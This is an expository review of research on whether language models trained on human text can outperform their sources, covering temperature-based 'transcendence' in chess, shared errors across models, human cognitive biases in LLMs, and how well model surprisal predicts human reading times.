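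In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) apply the simulator view to current assistants. They propose that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters and that post-training refines one of them, the Assistant. A base model can write good code but often doesn't, because good code is not always the most probable continuation. They are unsure how complete this account is, and think that much longer post-training could produce goal-directed behaviour that doesn't belong to any character.

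Assistants make some mistakes that seem unlike those of any human character, such as stating that 9.11 is larger than 9.9 or miscounting the letter r in "strawberry". Marks and colleagues compare them to a story in which a character says that water boils at 50°C. The author may have wanted the character to be wrong, or may not have known the boiling point. If a model's mistake comes from the character it is playing, a different prompt may remove it, but if the model itself lacks the knowledge or skill, choosing a better character won't help. This explanation is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test because it can account for mistakes whether or not they resemble people's.

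### Why an exact copy cannot beat the best expert

None of these arguments establishes how much better a model can be than its sources. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) gives the question a mathematical form, using "transcendence" to mean that a model earns a higher average reward than the best of the experts who produced its training data.

Suppose there are k experts, and that expert i gives answer y to question x with probability fᵢ(y|x). For each question in the training data, chance picks one expert to answer, and every expert is equally likely to be picked. With unlimited data and perfect training, the model that minimises the usual next-word loss learns the average of the experts' probabilities:

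f̄(y|x) = (1/k) Σᵢ fᵢ(y|x)

A reward r(x, y) scores each answer, for example 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and R is the average reward over all the test questions. When the model samples at temperature 1, each of its answers is in effect the answer of an expert picked at random. Its average reward is therefore the average of the experts' rewards:

R(f̄) = (1/k) Σᵢ R(fᵢ) ≤ maxᵢ R(fᵢ)

A model that exactly copies a group of experts is only as accurate as their average, so it can't outperform the best of them. If three experts are right 50%, 60% and 70% of the time, a model that reproduces their answers in equal proportion is right 60% of the time. More data or a larger network would not raise that figure.

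The proof assumes that every expert is equally likely to answer every question. Real writers choose their subjects, and when they choose well, the limit no longer holds.

### Low temperature as a vote

Lowering the temperature can also let a model outperform the best expert it was trained on. Near temperature zero, the model always gives the answer with the most support among the experts. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a majority vote, although the winning answer only needs more support than any other, not more than half. They prove that if always giving this answer scores higher on average than the best expert, sampling at any temperature below some threshold does too. Otherwise, no such threshold exists.

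Suppose a model learns from a single expert who knows the best answer to every question but replies at random 30% of the time. If the model copies the expert exactly, it also replies at random 30% of the time. At a low sampling temperature, the random replies disappear because none of them is as probable as the best answer, so the model outperforms the expert.

A vote among several experts can be right even when each expert is usually wrong. For example, if one expert gives the right answer 40% of the time and too high an answer 60% of the time, and another gives the right answer 40% of the time and too low an answer 60% of the time, an equal mixture of the two gives the right answer 40% of the time and each wrong answer 30% of the time. The most probable answer is therefore the right one.

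Whether a model can outperform the humans it was trained on depends on how their mistakes are distributed. Suppose that chess players find the best move in a position half the time and that their mistakes are spread evenly over five other moves. Each wrong move then has a probability of 0.10, so a model that always plays the most common move is always right. If 60% of players make the same mistake in another position and 40% find the best move, the same model is always wrong there. The table gives the chance that the model plays the best move in each position.

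| Temperature | Scattered mistakes | One shared mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 83% | 31% |
| 0.25 | 99% | 16% |
| Near 0 | 100% | 0% |

Lowering the sampling temperature cancels out errors that vary from person to person, but reinforces biases that people share. The model's answers become more consistent in both cases, so near temperature zero, asking again would not expose a shared mistake. At temperature 1, a user who asked several times would at least see that the answers differ.

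### Chess players and their blunders

To test the theory, Zhang and colleagues trained small models, with 50 million parameters each, on records of human chess games from the website Lichess. The full collection held about a billion games. They trained one model only on games by players rated up to 1000, another on games by players rated up to 1300, and a third on games by players rated up to 1500. The training data represented each game as a string of characters that gave the moves and the result. It did not include the rules, the players' ratings or pictures of the board.

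The team then rated the models by having each play 300 games against Stockfish, a chess program, at three levels of strength. A model that failed to produce a legal move in five attempts lost the game. At a temperature of 0.001, the models that had learned from players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 reached ratings of around 1500. The third model did not surpass the players it had learned from at any temperature.

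Most of the improvement came from a few positions. A weak player may play reasonably well for most of a game and then blunder at a decisive moment. If different players blunder in different ways, a low temperature removes the blunders and leaves the sensible moves. In 100 games by the 1000-rated model, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised its estimated chance of winning by 2.15 percentage points on average, and by more than five points in some positions. The share of its moves that matched the one Stockfish ranked best rose from 22.6% to 29.6%.

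Zhang and colleagues suspect that the third model failed because the players it learned from were too similar. A player rated 1000 may play like one rated 1500 who makes extra random mistakes, but the same may not be true of players rated 1500 and 2000. To check this, they measured how much players' moves varied in positions that occurred more than 100 times, mostly openings. Moves varied most in the games of players rated up to 1000 and least in the games of players rated up to 1500. This fits the theory, but they compared only three sets of games, and the measure leaves out most of the middle of the game, where positions rarely repeat. It is also possible that a network of this size, playing without a board, can't get much beyond 1500 whoever it learns from.

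The result partly answers an objection to Yudkowsky from a commenter called titotal, who predicted that a model trained on all human chess would learn to play human chess and that Stockfish would crush it. Zhang and colleagues' models did become better than the people they imitated, but even at its best the 1000-rated model would lose more games than it won against Stockfish's first level. Zhang and colleagues also warn that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions no human expert could find.

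The experiment partly supports both sides of the argument about human likeness. At temperature 1, a model blunders as often as the players it was trained on, and it surpasses them only when the operator lowers the temperature, so the gain in skill comes from departing from faithful imitation. Yet the model learned everything it knew about good moves from those same weak players, and the vote worked because more of them found a good move than agreed on any particular bad one. The experiment compared only behaviour and did not examine whether the models chose moves by anything like a human process.

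The team also ran existing language models with 163 million to 7 billion parameters on a reading comprehension test. Lower temperatures improved their scores. This shows that the cleaning effect isn't confined to chess, but not that the models outperformed the people who wrote their training text.

### When everyone makes the same mistake

Voting among several models, like voting among people, works less well when the voters make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) compared 15 models on multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but a vote doesn't identify which one. The paper attributes the vote's lower score to the correlated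 errors, but they probably don't account for the whole gap, because weaker models can outvote a stronger one even when their mistakes have little in common.

The models shared these errors with one another, but the result doesn't show that people make them too. Still, the models may well have picked them up from overlapping training text.

*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) defines a "shared-misconception rate", the probability that a model, when it is wrong, gives the one wrong answer that other mistaken models also tend to give. When the rate is low, mistaken models tend to give different answers, so agreement is a good sign that the models are right, but a high rate makes agreement misleading. Checking for agreement also cannot catch errors on questions where every model gives the same wrong answer, so the share of such questions sets a minimum error rate. If five models all make the same mistake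 on 4% of questions, a user who accepts only unanimous answers will still accept those mistakes, and will trust them more than many correct answers on which the models disagreed.

### Specialists, and facts that nobody put together

A model can avoid repeating a shared misconception if the people who know better also write more. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three ways in which a model can surpass its sources. In skill denoising, the model removes their scattered errors. In skill selection, it takes its answers on each subject mainly from the people who know that subject. In skill generalization, it combines pieces of knowledge that no single person had all of.

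They tested each in an invented world. They took a network of real facts, such as who holds which occupation or lives in which country, and had GPT-4o-mini replace the names with fictional ones, so that no model could have already learned the facts. Simulated experts then wrote paragraphs about this world, each working from its own partly false version of the facts.

In the denoising experiment, each of 100 experts knew a random 20% of the facts and had an independently chosen false version of the rest. GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, learned from their paragraphs and then completed over 80% of the facts correctly at temperature zero. At temperature 1, its accuracy stayed close to that of a single expert. About 20 experts agree on the truth about any given fact, while the other 80 hold many different false versions, so the true version is the most common even though most experts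 are wrong.

Selection drops the assumption behind the ceiling. The weight of each expert now depends on the question:

f̄(y|x) = Σᵢ g(i|x) fᵢ(y|x)

Here g(i|x) is the share of the text about question x that expert i wrote. In an invented example, a lawyer and a doctor are each right 90% of the time in their own field and 30% of the time in the other's. On a test with equal numbers of legal and medical questions, each scores 60%. If each writes 80% of the text in their own field and 20% in the other's, a model that exactly reproduces their combined text, rather than either writer's, scores 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 30% = 78%. It outscores both experts at temperature 1, without any voting.

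For two experts a and b, Abreu and colleagues prove that selection can work at all only if, averaged over the test questions,

(reward of a − reward of b) × (share of a − share of b) > 0

People must tend to write more on the questions where they do better, but this condition isn't sufficient. An expert who was better on every subject and wrote the most about each one would satisfy it, yet no mixture of that expert and a weaker one could beat the stronger expert at temperature 1.

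In the experiment on selection, each expert knew 1% or 10% of the facts, concentrated in certain areas. The team varied how closely the experts kept to those areas. The model's accuracy rose as the experts kept more closely to their own areas, and it was nearly perfect when there were enough experts who mostly did.

How far this carries over to real text depends on who writes it. If 90 people in 100 hold a misconception and the other ten are specialists, each specialist has to write more than nine times as much on the subject as each of the others before the truth becomes the most common answer. That is plausible for contract law, where lawyers write most of the text, but less plausible for a popular belief about health that millions of people repeat online.

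Generalization was the most difficult. Abreu and colleagues asked questions that required two facts from different experts. A real-world equivalent is asking where a book's author was born when one person knows who wrote the book and another knows the author's birthplace. A model with a billion parameters had learned nearly all the single facts and had been trained on 80,000 examples of combining facts that one expert knew. It correctly answered 34% of the questions that no single expert could, compared with 20% for a simple strategy of guessing from which names and relations often occur together. Wording the single facts in more varied ways raised its score to 37%.

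When the team had the model first write down the linking fact, such as the author's name, its accuracy rose to over 60%. Each half of the problem was then an ordinary question that some expert could answer. This supports Christiano's suggestion that a model can get some of its ability through steps that a person might write, although the researchers chose the format of the steps in this experiment.

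Abreu and colleagues leave out what they call skill discovery, and their simulated experts already hold all the facts the model needs. In October 2026, however, OpenAI published 722 mathematics papers by one of its models. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports results in 372 groups from about 4,000 problems. This is strong evidence that a model that starts from human text is not capped at human level. The results can't be credited to imitation alone, because developers now also use reinforcement learning to reward models for correct solutions, and this very probably contributed.

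## How human judgment errors change as models grow

A model that proves new theorems may still make the mistakes that most people make. A model trained on human writing is most likely to keep the errors that people share, since lowering the sampling temperature doesn't remove them. Researchers look for these errors by giving models tests that psychologists designed for people. These tests measure behavioural match in the narrow sense of making the same errors as people.

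Larger and newer models mostly make fewer human-like errors on questions of logic and probability. The results are mixed for choices, such as whether to take a gamble, and one detailed study found that models' choices became more human-like. It is hard to tell how much of any change comes from size, because developers usually change the training data and post-training as well.

### Three early findings

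*Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022) studied the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. For example, if all students read and some readers write essays, it doesn't follow that some students write essays, because those readers might all be non-students. Many people accept the argument anyway. They are much less likely to accept it when "write essays" is changed to "are professors", although the logic is the same.

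The team gave newly written arguments of this kind to people and to five models, including GPT-3.5 and versions of Google's PaLM 2. People and all five models were more accurate when the believable answer was also the logical one. The models also tended to struggle with the same individual arguments as people did.

Another test was the Wason selection task. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the rule is that a card with D on one side has 3 on the other. To test the rule, you have to turn over D and 7, but people often choose 3 instead of 7. They do much better when the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21. Realistic wording helped the models more than it helped the human participants, so the models showed a stronger version of this human effect even though they were generally more accurate.

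These content effects outlasted the models in that study. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) cites later work that found them in further kinds of logic problem. In 2026 a research contest, SemEval, scored systems on both accuracy and content effect (CE), using a formula that *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) gives as

score = accuracy / (1 + ln(1 + CE))

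A system with no content effect gets a score equal to its accuracy, while a content effect of 5 divides that accuracy by about 2.8. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) cites evidence that models learn reasoning mechanisms that work for any content, but that these mechanisms are entangled with knowledge of the world. The UFAL-CUNI system translated each argument into logical notation and used a separate theorem prover to check it. According to *ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), there is still no simple and effective way to separate content from logic inside a model.

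*Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski, 2022) found that GPT-3 made errors on trick questions that closely resembled human intuition, while ChatGPT and GPT-4 avoided them. The study used the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose best-known item asks how much a ball costs if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer 10 cents, but the ball costs 5. The result doesn't show that size was responsible for the improvement, since ChatGPT had also had post-training that the original GPT-3 lacked. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) describes the result as an early sign that such training changes a model's biases.

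TruthfulQA, a test that Lin, Hilton and Evans published in 2021, gave the opposite result. Its 817 questions invite common misconceptions, such as what happens to people who often crack their knuckles. Within several model families, the larger models were generally less truthful, which makes sense if a better predictor of human text also predicts popular falsehoods better. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4's base model did only slightly better on this test than GPT-3.5, and that post-training improved it a lot. So the original worry applies most directly to base models, and making them larger did little by itself to remove it.

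### Beliefs and preferences in twelve models

*Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026) separates two kinds of question that earlier studies had often combined. Its 16 questions come from published experiments on people. Ten test beliefs, meaning judgments about what is true or likely, for errors such as base-rate neglect, anchoring and overconfidence. The other six test preferences, meaning choices between outcomes, for patterns such as loss aversion, in which a loss matters more than a gain of the same size.

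The team tested three models from each of four families:

| Family | Large, newer | Smaller, newer | Older |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
| Claude | Claude 3 Opus | Claude 3 Haiku | Claude 2 |
| Gemini | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Gemini 1.0 Pro |
| Llama | Llama 3 70B | Llama 3 8B | Llama 2 70B |

Each model answered each question 100 times at a temperature of 0.5. An answer counted as human-like if it was irrational and matched the most common human answer. Claude 2 gave mostly human-like answers to one of the six preference questions, Claude 3 Haiku to three and Claude 3 Opus to four. The trend was the opposite for the ten belief questions, of which Gemini 1.0 Pro answered two correctly, Gemini 1.5 Flash five and Gemini 1.5 Pro all ten.

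Bini and colleagues then used regressions to estimate how much the probability of each kind of answer differed between newer and older models, and between larger and smaller ones, allowing for differences between model families. The table gives these differences in percentage points.

| Answers | Newer rather than older | Larger rather than smaller |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences, rational | −23.1 | −33.1 |
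| Preferences, human-like | +27.3 | +21.6 (not significant) |
| Beliefs, rational | +40.9 | +23.9 |
| Beliefs, human-like | −33.3 | −15.7 |

All the other changes were statistically significant at the 5% level. So larger models were clearly less likely to give the rational answer about preferences, but the evidence that they gave the human answer instead is weaker. Some of their answers were neither rational nor human. On a question about how people weigh small probabilities, for example, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro never gave the rational answer or the human one.

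The results on preferences rest on only six questions. The team accounted for correlation between answers to the same question, but the usual method for doing so tends to understate uncertainty with so few questions. The comparison by size is also imperfect because it treats GPT-4o as a smaller version of GPT-4, although OpenAI has not published the size of either model and GPT-4o scored slightly higher on a standard test of knowledge.

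### Why beliefs and preferences might diverge

One of the preference questions has two parts. In the first, a person receives $1,000 and chooses between another $500 for certain and an even chance of another $1,000 or nothing. In the second, the person receives $2,000 and chooses between losing $500 for certain and an even chance of losing $1,000 or nothing. The final amounts are the same in both parts:

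- the certain option leaves the person with $1,500
- the gamble leaves the person with $1,000 or $2,000, with equal probability

Expected utility theory, the standard of rationality in the study, assigns a value u to each final level of wealth. If W is what the person already owned, then in both parts they should take the certain option if

u(W + 1,500) > ½u(W + 1,000) + ½u(W + 2,000)

and the gamble if the inequality is reversed. Most people take the certain gain in the first part and gamble in the second, because the second part describes the outcomes as losses. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro did the same on all 100 runs. Llama 3 70B took the certain option both times on every run.

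The scoring is stricter than expected utility theory. Someone who enjoys risk could gamble in both parts without violating the theory, but Bini and colleagues would have counted this as neither rational nor human-like. That doesn't affect the three models that switched, because switching is inconsistent whatever a person's taste for risk. A user who asked one of these models for financial advice could get opposite recommendations by describing the same outcomes as gains or as losses. Each recommendation would look sensible alone, but the model would have failed to be robust to rewording.

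The belief task was a forecast. A model saw a chart of 40 numbers that a computer had generated by the rule

xₜ = μ + ρxₜ₋₁ + random noise

and predicted the next ones. Here ρ measures how strongly each number depends on the one before. If μ is 0, ρ is 0.2 and the last number was 50, the best forecast is 10. People tend to overestimate ρ, and someone who took it to be 0.6 would forecast 30. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro implied values close to the true ρ when they forecast one step ahead. GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash overestimated it much as people do.

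Even the large models overestimated ρ when they forecast five steps ahead, and, as in people, the error was greatest when ρ was low. Telling the models the form of the equation made their one-step forecasts more biased, although the same information made no difference to people in the original experiment.

Anyone with the equation can calculate the correct forecast, and more data and computation can bring a model closer to it. Bini and colleagues suggest this is one reason beliefs became more rational. Neither part of the gambling question has a correct answer on its own, so a person who rated the model's two replies separately might approve of both. Training on human ratings could therefore reward the answers people like without exposing the contradiction. Bini and colleagues similarly suspect that this training made preferences more human-like, but they didn't test either explanation.

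They found some support for the trend in a more realistic task, in which models looked at 1,000 charts of share prices and decided how much to invest. People's investments depend partly on which price movements stand out in the chart, and larger models generally moved towards this pattern. But by the study's first measure of how much the movements stood out, only Claude 3 Opus showed the positive relationship found in people. The estimates for GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro were less negative than those for their smaller versions, but still slightly below zero.

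Newer research also suggests that human-like preferences don't all strengthen together. Economists measure loss aversion with λ, the weight a person gives losses relative to gains, so a λ of 1 means no loss aversion. Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 estimate for people was 2.25. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) reports values between 0.88 and 1.59 for nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), Qwen3 models that reason before answering had values of about 1. Even in the older study, GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B gave the rational answer to the loss-aversion question every time.

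The nine models did resemble people in other ways. When a gamble and a certain payment had the same average value, most usually took the payment. Prospect theory, Tversky and Kahneman's account of how people choose under risk, described the choices of eight of the nine better than the alternatives did. But preferring certainty when the averages are equal is ordinary caution, which expected utility theory allows, so prospect theory's good fit doesn't by itself show that those choices were errors.

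### Asking a model to be rational

An instruction might solve the problem if a model behaves like a person only because nobody told it otherwise. Bini and colleagues added one sentence asking the model to think of itself as a rational investor who uses expected utility. Across the 12 models, the share of rational answers rose by 4.3 percentage points on preferences and 3.3 points on beliefs, though the increase on beliefs was significant only at the 10% level. Asking the models to think of themselves as ordinary retail investors lowered the share of rational answers on preferences by 3.9 points and had no significant effect on beliefs.

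Adding more detailed help to the single sentence did not make the models' answers more rational. Bini and colleagues tested two additions on the three questions drawn from prospect theory. A four-step procedure for calculating expected utility had no significant effect. A summary of Kahneman and Tversky's findings, with an instruction to avoid the mistakes it described, reduced rational answers by 29 points and raised human-like answers by about 20 points, though that increase was significant only at the 10% level. The models may have copied the behavior the summary described. Bini and colleagues attribute the result to too much information, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

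The required format may also have limited how much the instructions helped. It put the choice before the explanation, so a model that followed it chose before writing any reasoning.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBias*, likewise found that instructions work for some biases and backfire for others. They tested GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B. On multiple-choice opinion questions, the models picked the first option 77–79% of the time, compared with 36.8% by chance. Debiasing prompts greatly reduced this dependence on order, but lowered accuracy by 4.4% on judgment tasks, which included anchoring and base-rate problems. Order bias may have been easier to remove because a warning not to favour the first option identifies exactly what to ignore, whereas correcting a probability estimate requires working out how much to change it.

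### Eight biases in 45 models

In *The Bias is in the Details*, Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025) tested 45 models, far more than Bini and colleagues did, ranging from half a billion parameters to commercial systems such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Working with psychologists, they wrote 220 scenarios covering eight biases and filled in the specifics of each in 25 ways. They then wrote every version at five levels of detail. The models gave over 2.8 million answers, and the share that showed the bias being tested ranged from 17.8% for OpenAI's o4-mini to 57.3% for the smallest Qwen2.5 model.

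The Qwen2.5 family is useful for studying the effect of size because its seven models are from the same generation. The table gives the percentage of biased answers for five of them, calculated from the study's scores. Framing means responding differently to equivalent descriptions, and representativeness means judging by how well something fits a stereotype.

| Parameters | All eight biases | Framing | Prospect theory | Representativeness |
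|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 57.3% | 70.4% | 59.0% | 57.2% |
| 3 billion | 40.5% | 65.2% | 49.8% | 50.0% |
| 14 billion | 33.7% | 63.5% | 35.5% | 60.9% |
| 32 billion | 30.6% | 39.8% | 33.6% | 59.9% |
| 72 billion | 30.6% | 44.2% | 37.4% | 59.5% |

Larger size reduced some biases but left others largely in place. Bias fell with size up to 32 billion parameters and then stopped falling, while representativeness hardly changed. Across all the models, size accounted for about 20% of the variation in the tendency to read a good or bad meaning into an ambiguous situation, the bias it predicted best, and for less than 1% in representativeness. Knipper and colleagues state in their abstract that a size above 32 billion parameters can reduce bias in 39.5% of cases, but in their conclusion they give 39.5% as the largest reduction.

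The prospect theory results seem to contradict Bini and colleagues' finding that larger models were less rational about preferences, but the two studies define the error differently. In one of Knipper and colleagues' examples, a player can take 100 coins for certain or accept a gamble with an 80% chance of winning 200 and a 20% chance of losing 50. The gamble is worth 150 coins on average, so the study counts taking the 100 as biased. But a cautious person could consistently prefer the 100 coins without breaking any rule of expected utility. Both studies could be right if larger models become better at choosing the option with the higher average but still change their choice when a question describes gains as losses.

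Some of the representativeness questions have a similar problem. One question describes two people, one in overalls and the other in dress clothes, and asks which is the electrician and which is the therapist. The study treats the two possibilities as equally likely and counts a guess based on clothing as biased. But clothes are some evidence of a person's job, so a model that makes this guess may be using the evidence correctly. This could partly explain why larger models did not improve.

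The scoring also favours incompetent models in one respect, because it measures resistance to bias as the share of answers that don't show the bias, and irrelevant answers count towards that share. If small models gave more irrelevant answers than large ones, the results understate how much resistance improves with size. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* mentions that this kind of research also doesn't always distinguish a model that resists a bias from one that errs in the opposite direction.

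More detailed prompts had about as much effect in Knipper and colleagues' study as the rational-investor sentence had in the other study. Their fourth level of prompts added specific subtasks and often asked for objective or accurate answers. These prompts reduced biased answers to 34.5% on average, from 39.0% with the shortest prompts. But overattribution, the tendency to blame a person's character for behaviour that circumstances might explain, rose from 33.3% to 45.3%.

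### Classic puzzles in the training data

Most famous tests of human judgment have been in print for decades, along with their solutions. A model that correctly answers "5 cents" to the bat-and-ball problem may have worked out the answer or memorized it from its training text. Larger models memorize more of that text, so their error rates on classic puzzles could fall without any change in how they handle unfamiliar problems.

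Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026), in *How Reliable Are LLMs When It Comes to Playing Dice?*, found signs that memorization explains part of the improvement. Recent models no longer made the old errors on classic psychological tests, although the paper gives no figures for this. The main experiment tested eight models, including ChatGPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1, with and without explicit reasoning, on 50 standard probability exercises and 20 counterintuitive ones. Average accuracy was 96% on the standard exercises and 59% on the counterintuitive ones, where the best model, ChatGPT 5.4 Thinking, scored 84%.

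The gap between 96% and 59% doesn't measure susceptibility to human intuition alone, because the two sets of exercises also differ in familiarity. The standard exercises came from a published textbook, while the team wrote or reworded the counterintuitive ones to make them hard to recognise. A better comparison paired well-known paradoxes with disguised versions that had the same mathematical structure. The models were almost perfect on most of the originals, but their performance fell by more than 20% on average on the disguised versions. The true effect of familiarity may be larger, because some models recognised the originals despite the disguise.

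One puzzle changed the answer as well as the story. In the original Monty Hall problem, a contestant picks one of three doors, and the host, who knows where the car is, opens another door to reveal an animal. Switching to the remaining door wins the car two times in three. In the new version the contestant wants a particular sheep, which the host can't tell from an ordinary one. The host opens one of the other doors at random from those that hide a sheep, and reveals the ordinary sheep. There are three cases, each starting with a probability of 1/3:

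- If the first door hides the wanted sheep, the host is certain to reveal the ordinary one, so this case keeps its full weight of 1/3.
- If the first door hides the car, the host reveals the ordinary sheep half the time, so the weight is 1/6.
- If the first door hides the ordinary sheep, the host can't reveal it, so the weight is 0.

The first door therefore hides the wanted sheep with probability (1/3) ÷ (1/3 + 1/6) = 2/3, and the contestant should stay. Several models answered "switch". They seem to have memorised the correct solution to the original puzzle and applied it here, where it doesn't fit, as a person who half remembered the puzzle might. This differs from the usual human error, which is to think that switching makes no difference in the original puzzle.

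Misleading hints had a similarly mixed effect. Accuracy fell by 11% relative to its original level when the prompt suggested a wrong number of the kind that human intuition produces, and by 34% when it contained a wrong solution written by another model. Avena and colleagues think such solutions mislead models because they look so much like correct ones. They also cite an earlier study in which many of the models' wrong answers came from faulty calculation or inconsistent reasoning rather than any known human bias. Fewer human-like errors on a test do not guarantee that the remaining errors are rare, or that a person would expect them.

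The other studies vary in how likely models are to have seen their questions before. Lampinen and colleagues wrote new arguments and collected human answers to them, and Knipper and colleagues wrote their own scenarios. Models might still recognise the general type of question, but they can't simply recall answers to items they have never seen. Bini and colleagues used published questions with little change, so familiarity could account for some of the correct answers about beliefs. Their forecasting task is stronger evidence because a computer generated each series of numbers afresh.

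Familiarity could also make answers about preferences more human-like. The literature on prospect theory describes at length what most people choose, and a larger model may have learned those descriptions better. Models became less rational when the prompt included the summary of Kahneman and Tversky's findings, which suggests that describing a bias in the prompt can encourage it. These studies didn't test whether training on such descriptions has the same effect.

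### Whether models amplify human bias

Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji (2026) argue in *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* that models exaggerate human biases and that many of these biases grow with each generation. If this held for judgment in general, it would contradict the improvement on beliefs. The paper is a commentary that reviews their own and others' experiments, so the strength of its argument depends on what those experiments measured.

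Most of these studies measured social judgment. In one, models judged speakers of African American English and Standard American English who said the same things. Several widely used models were more likely to assign speakers of African American English to lower-status jobs, convict them and sentence them to death. Other studies found that models infer character from faces. Marin-Llobet and colleagues argue that training on human ratings teaches models to give unprejudiced answers to direct questions but leaves the underlying associations in place, so overt bias falls while hidden bias persists or grows.

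They cite five works for the claim that models amplify bias. Three concern dialect, faces and stereotypes in generated images, and the other two concern moral decisions and how GPT-4o's attitudes shift after it writes in favour of a position. The five works they cite for growth across model generations all concern social bias. This is serious evidence about how models treat people, but it doesn't show that newer models make more errors in logic or probability. Direct comparisons of those errors mostly point to newer models making fewer.

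Huang and colleagues tested three models on questions where a stereotype suggests an answer but the text gives no basis for one. Between 83% and 91% of the time, the models correctly replied that nobody could tell. These results seem more reassuring than Marin-Llobet and colleagues', but the two are compatible. Huang and colleagues' questions mention the social groups openly, and Marin-Llobet and colleagues argue that models pass such tests while failing indirect ones.

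Social bias can also be an error in the task itself. Marin-Llobet and colleagues describe an experiment in which models chose between candidates from invented social groups whose true quality the researchers had controlled. The models still developed preferences between the groups. These preferences could not have come from existing human prejudice against the groups. They also would not have given an employer any better reason to choose one candidate over another.

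## Why better word predictors match human reading less well

Tests of judgment compare people's final answers with those of models. Reading allows a comparison at every word, because people slow down at unexpected words and a language model assigns each word a probability. If those probabilities match people's expectations, they should predict where readers slow down. This kind of behavioural match concerns expectations rather than right and wrong answers.

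Among small models, those that predict text better usually predict reading times better too. Larger models often reverse this relationship.

### From probabilities to reading times

The usual measure of how unexpected a word is, surprisal, is the same quantity as the training loss for that word:

surprisal(word) = −log₂ p(word | the words before it)

With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit. Suppose that after "The nurse checked his blood", a model gives "pressure" a probability of 1/2, "sugar" 1/8 and "type" 1/64. Their surprisals are 1, 3 and 6 bits. According to surprisal theory, which *Probing for Reading Times* (2026) summarises, reading time rises in a straight line with surprisal:

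reading time = a + b × surprisal

If a is 250 milliseconds and b is 4 milliseconds per bit (invented figures), a reader should spend 254 milliseconds on "pressure", 262 on "sugar" and 274 on "type".

Researchers collect reading times in two main ways. In self-paced reading, participants press a button to reveal each word, and a computer records the time between presses. In eye tracking, a camera records how long their eyes rest on each word. Researchers then fit two regressions to these times. The baseline regression uses simple properties such as a word's length and its position in the sentence. The full regression adds the model's surprisal, often including that of the previous word or two, because a difficult word can slow down the reading of the next. The score is the improvement:

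ΔLL = log-likelihood of the full regression − log-likelihood of the baseline

A higher ΔLL means that the model's surprisal better predicts how long people take to read. The regression fits b to the reading times, so halving all of a model's surprisals would not change its score. The fit gets worse only when surprisal changes by different proportions for different words and reading times don't reflect those differences.

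### Larger models and familiar names

Oh and Schuler (2022), in *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, tested 17 models from three families, ranging from 124 million to 66 billion parameters. They used self-paced reading times from 181 people who read ten stories, and eye-tracking data from ten people who read 67 newspaper editorials. In all three families, the smallest model fitted both datasets best. Larger models predicted the text better but fitted the reading data less well. Earlier studies had found the opposite, but with much smaller models.

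The largest errors were on nouns and adjectives, especially names. A model can easily predict "Presley" after "Elvis". People take longer to process a name than a common noun such as "singer", perhaps because the name brings many associations to mind. As models grew, their surprisal on such words fell, and the regressions increasingly underestimated how long people spend reading them.

The same change can cause errors on other words. In the invented example below, people slow down by 20 milliseconds on a name and by 10 on "and". The small model's surprisals fit these times exactly if each bit adds 2.5 milliseconds. The large model's surprisal is lower for the name but not for "and". The best fit is then 3.75 milliseconds per bit, which predicts too little slowing on the name and too much on "and".

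| Word | Readers' slowdown | Small model | Predicted slowdown | Large model | Predicted slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | 20 ms | 8 bits | 20 ms | 4 bits | 15 ms |
| "and" | 10 ms | 4 bits | 10 ms | 4 bits | 15 ms |

Oh and Schuler found this pattern. Their regressions for larger models overestimated reading times on conjunctions and words like "could", although the models' surprisals for those words had changed relatively little.

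Oh, Yue and Schuler (2024), in *Frequency Explains the Inverse Correlation of Large Language Models' Size*, offered a simpler explanation, that larger models predict rare words too well. They added a fourth family of models, Pythia, and two more sets of reading times, and sorted the words into five equal groups by frequency. As model size increased, the fit to reading times fell most steeply for the rarest words.

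Pythia's developers had saved copies of the models throughout training, so the team could see when the divergence began. For the first 1,000 training steps, or about two billion tokens, models of all sizes made similar predictions, and learning more about rare words improved their fit to readers. After that, the larger models kept improving on rare words faster than the smaller ones, and their fit got worse. When the team limited the models to the previous nine tokens, the larger models lost more of their ability to predict rare words but still predicted them better than the smaller models did. Their advantage therefore came partly from using more distant context and partly from stronger links between neighbouring words.

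This explanation makes the poor fit look fairly harmless. A reader slows down at an unfamiliar surname because they haven't seen it often enough to predict it, and there's no reason to expect the same difficulty in a model trained on text that contains the name thousands of times.

### Brain scans, word pairs and Chinese readers

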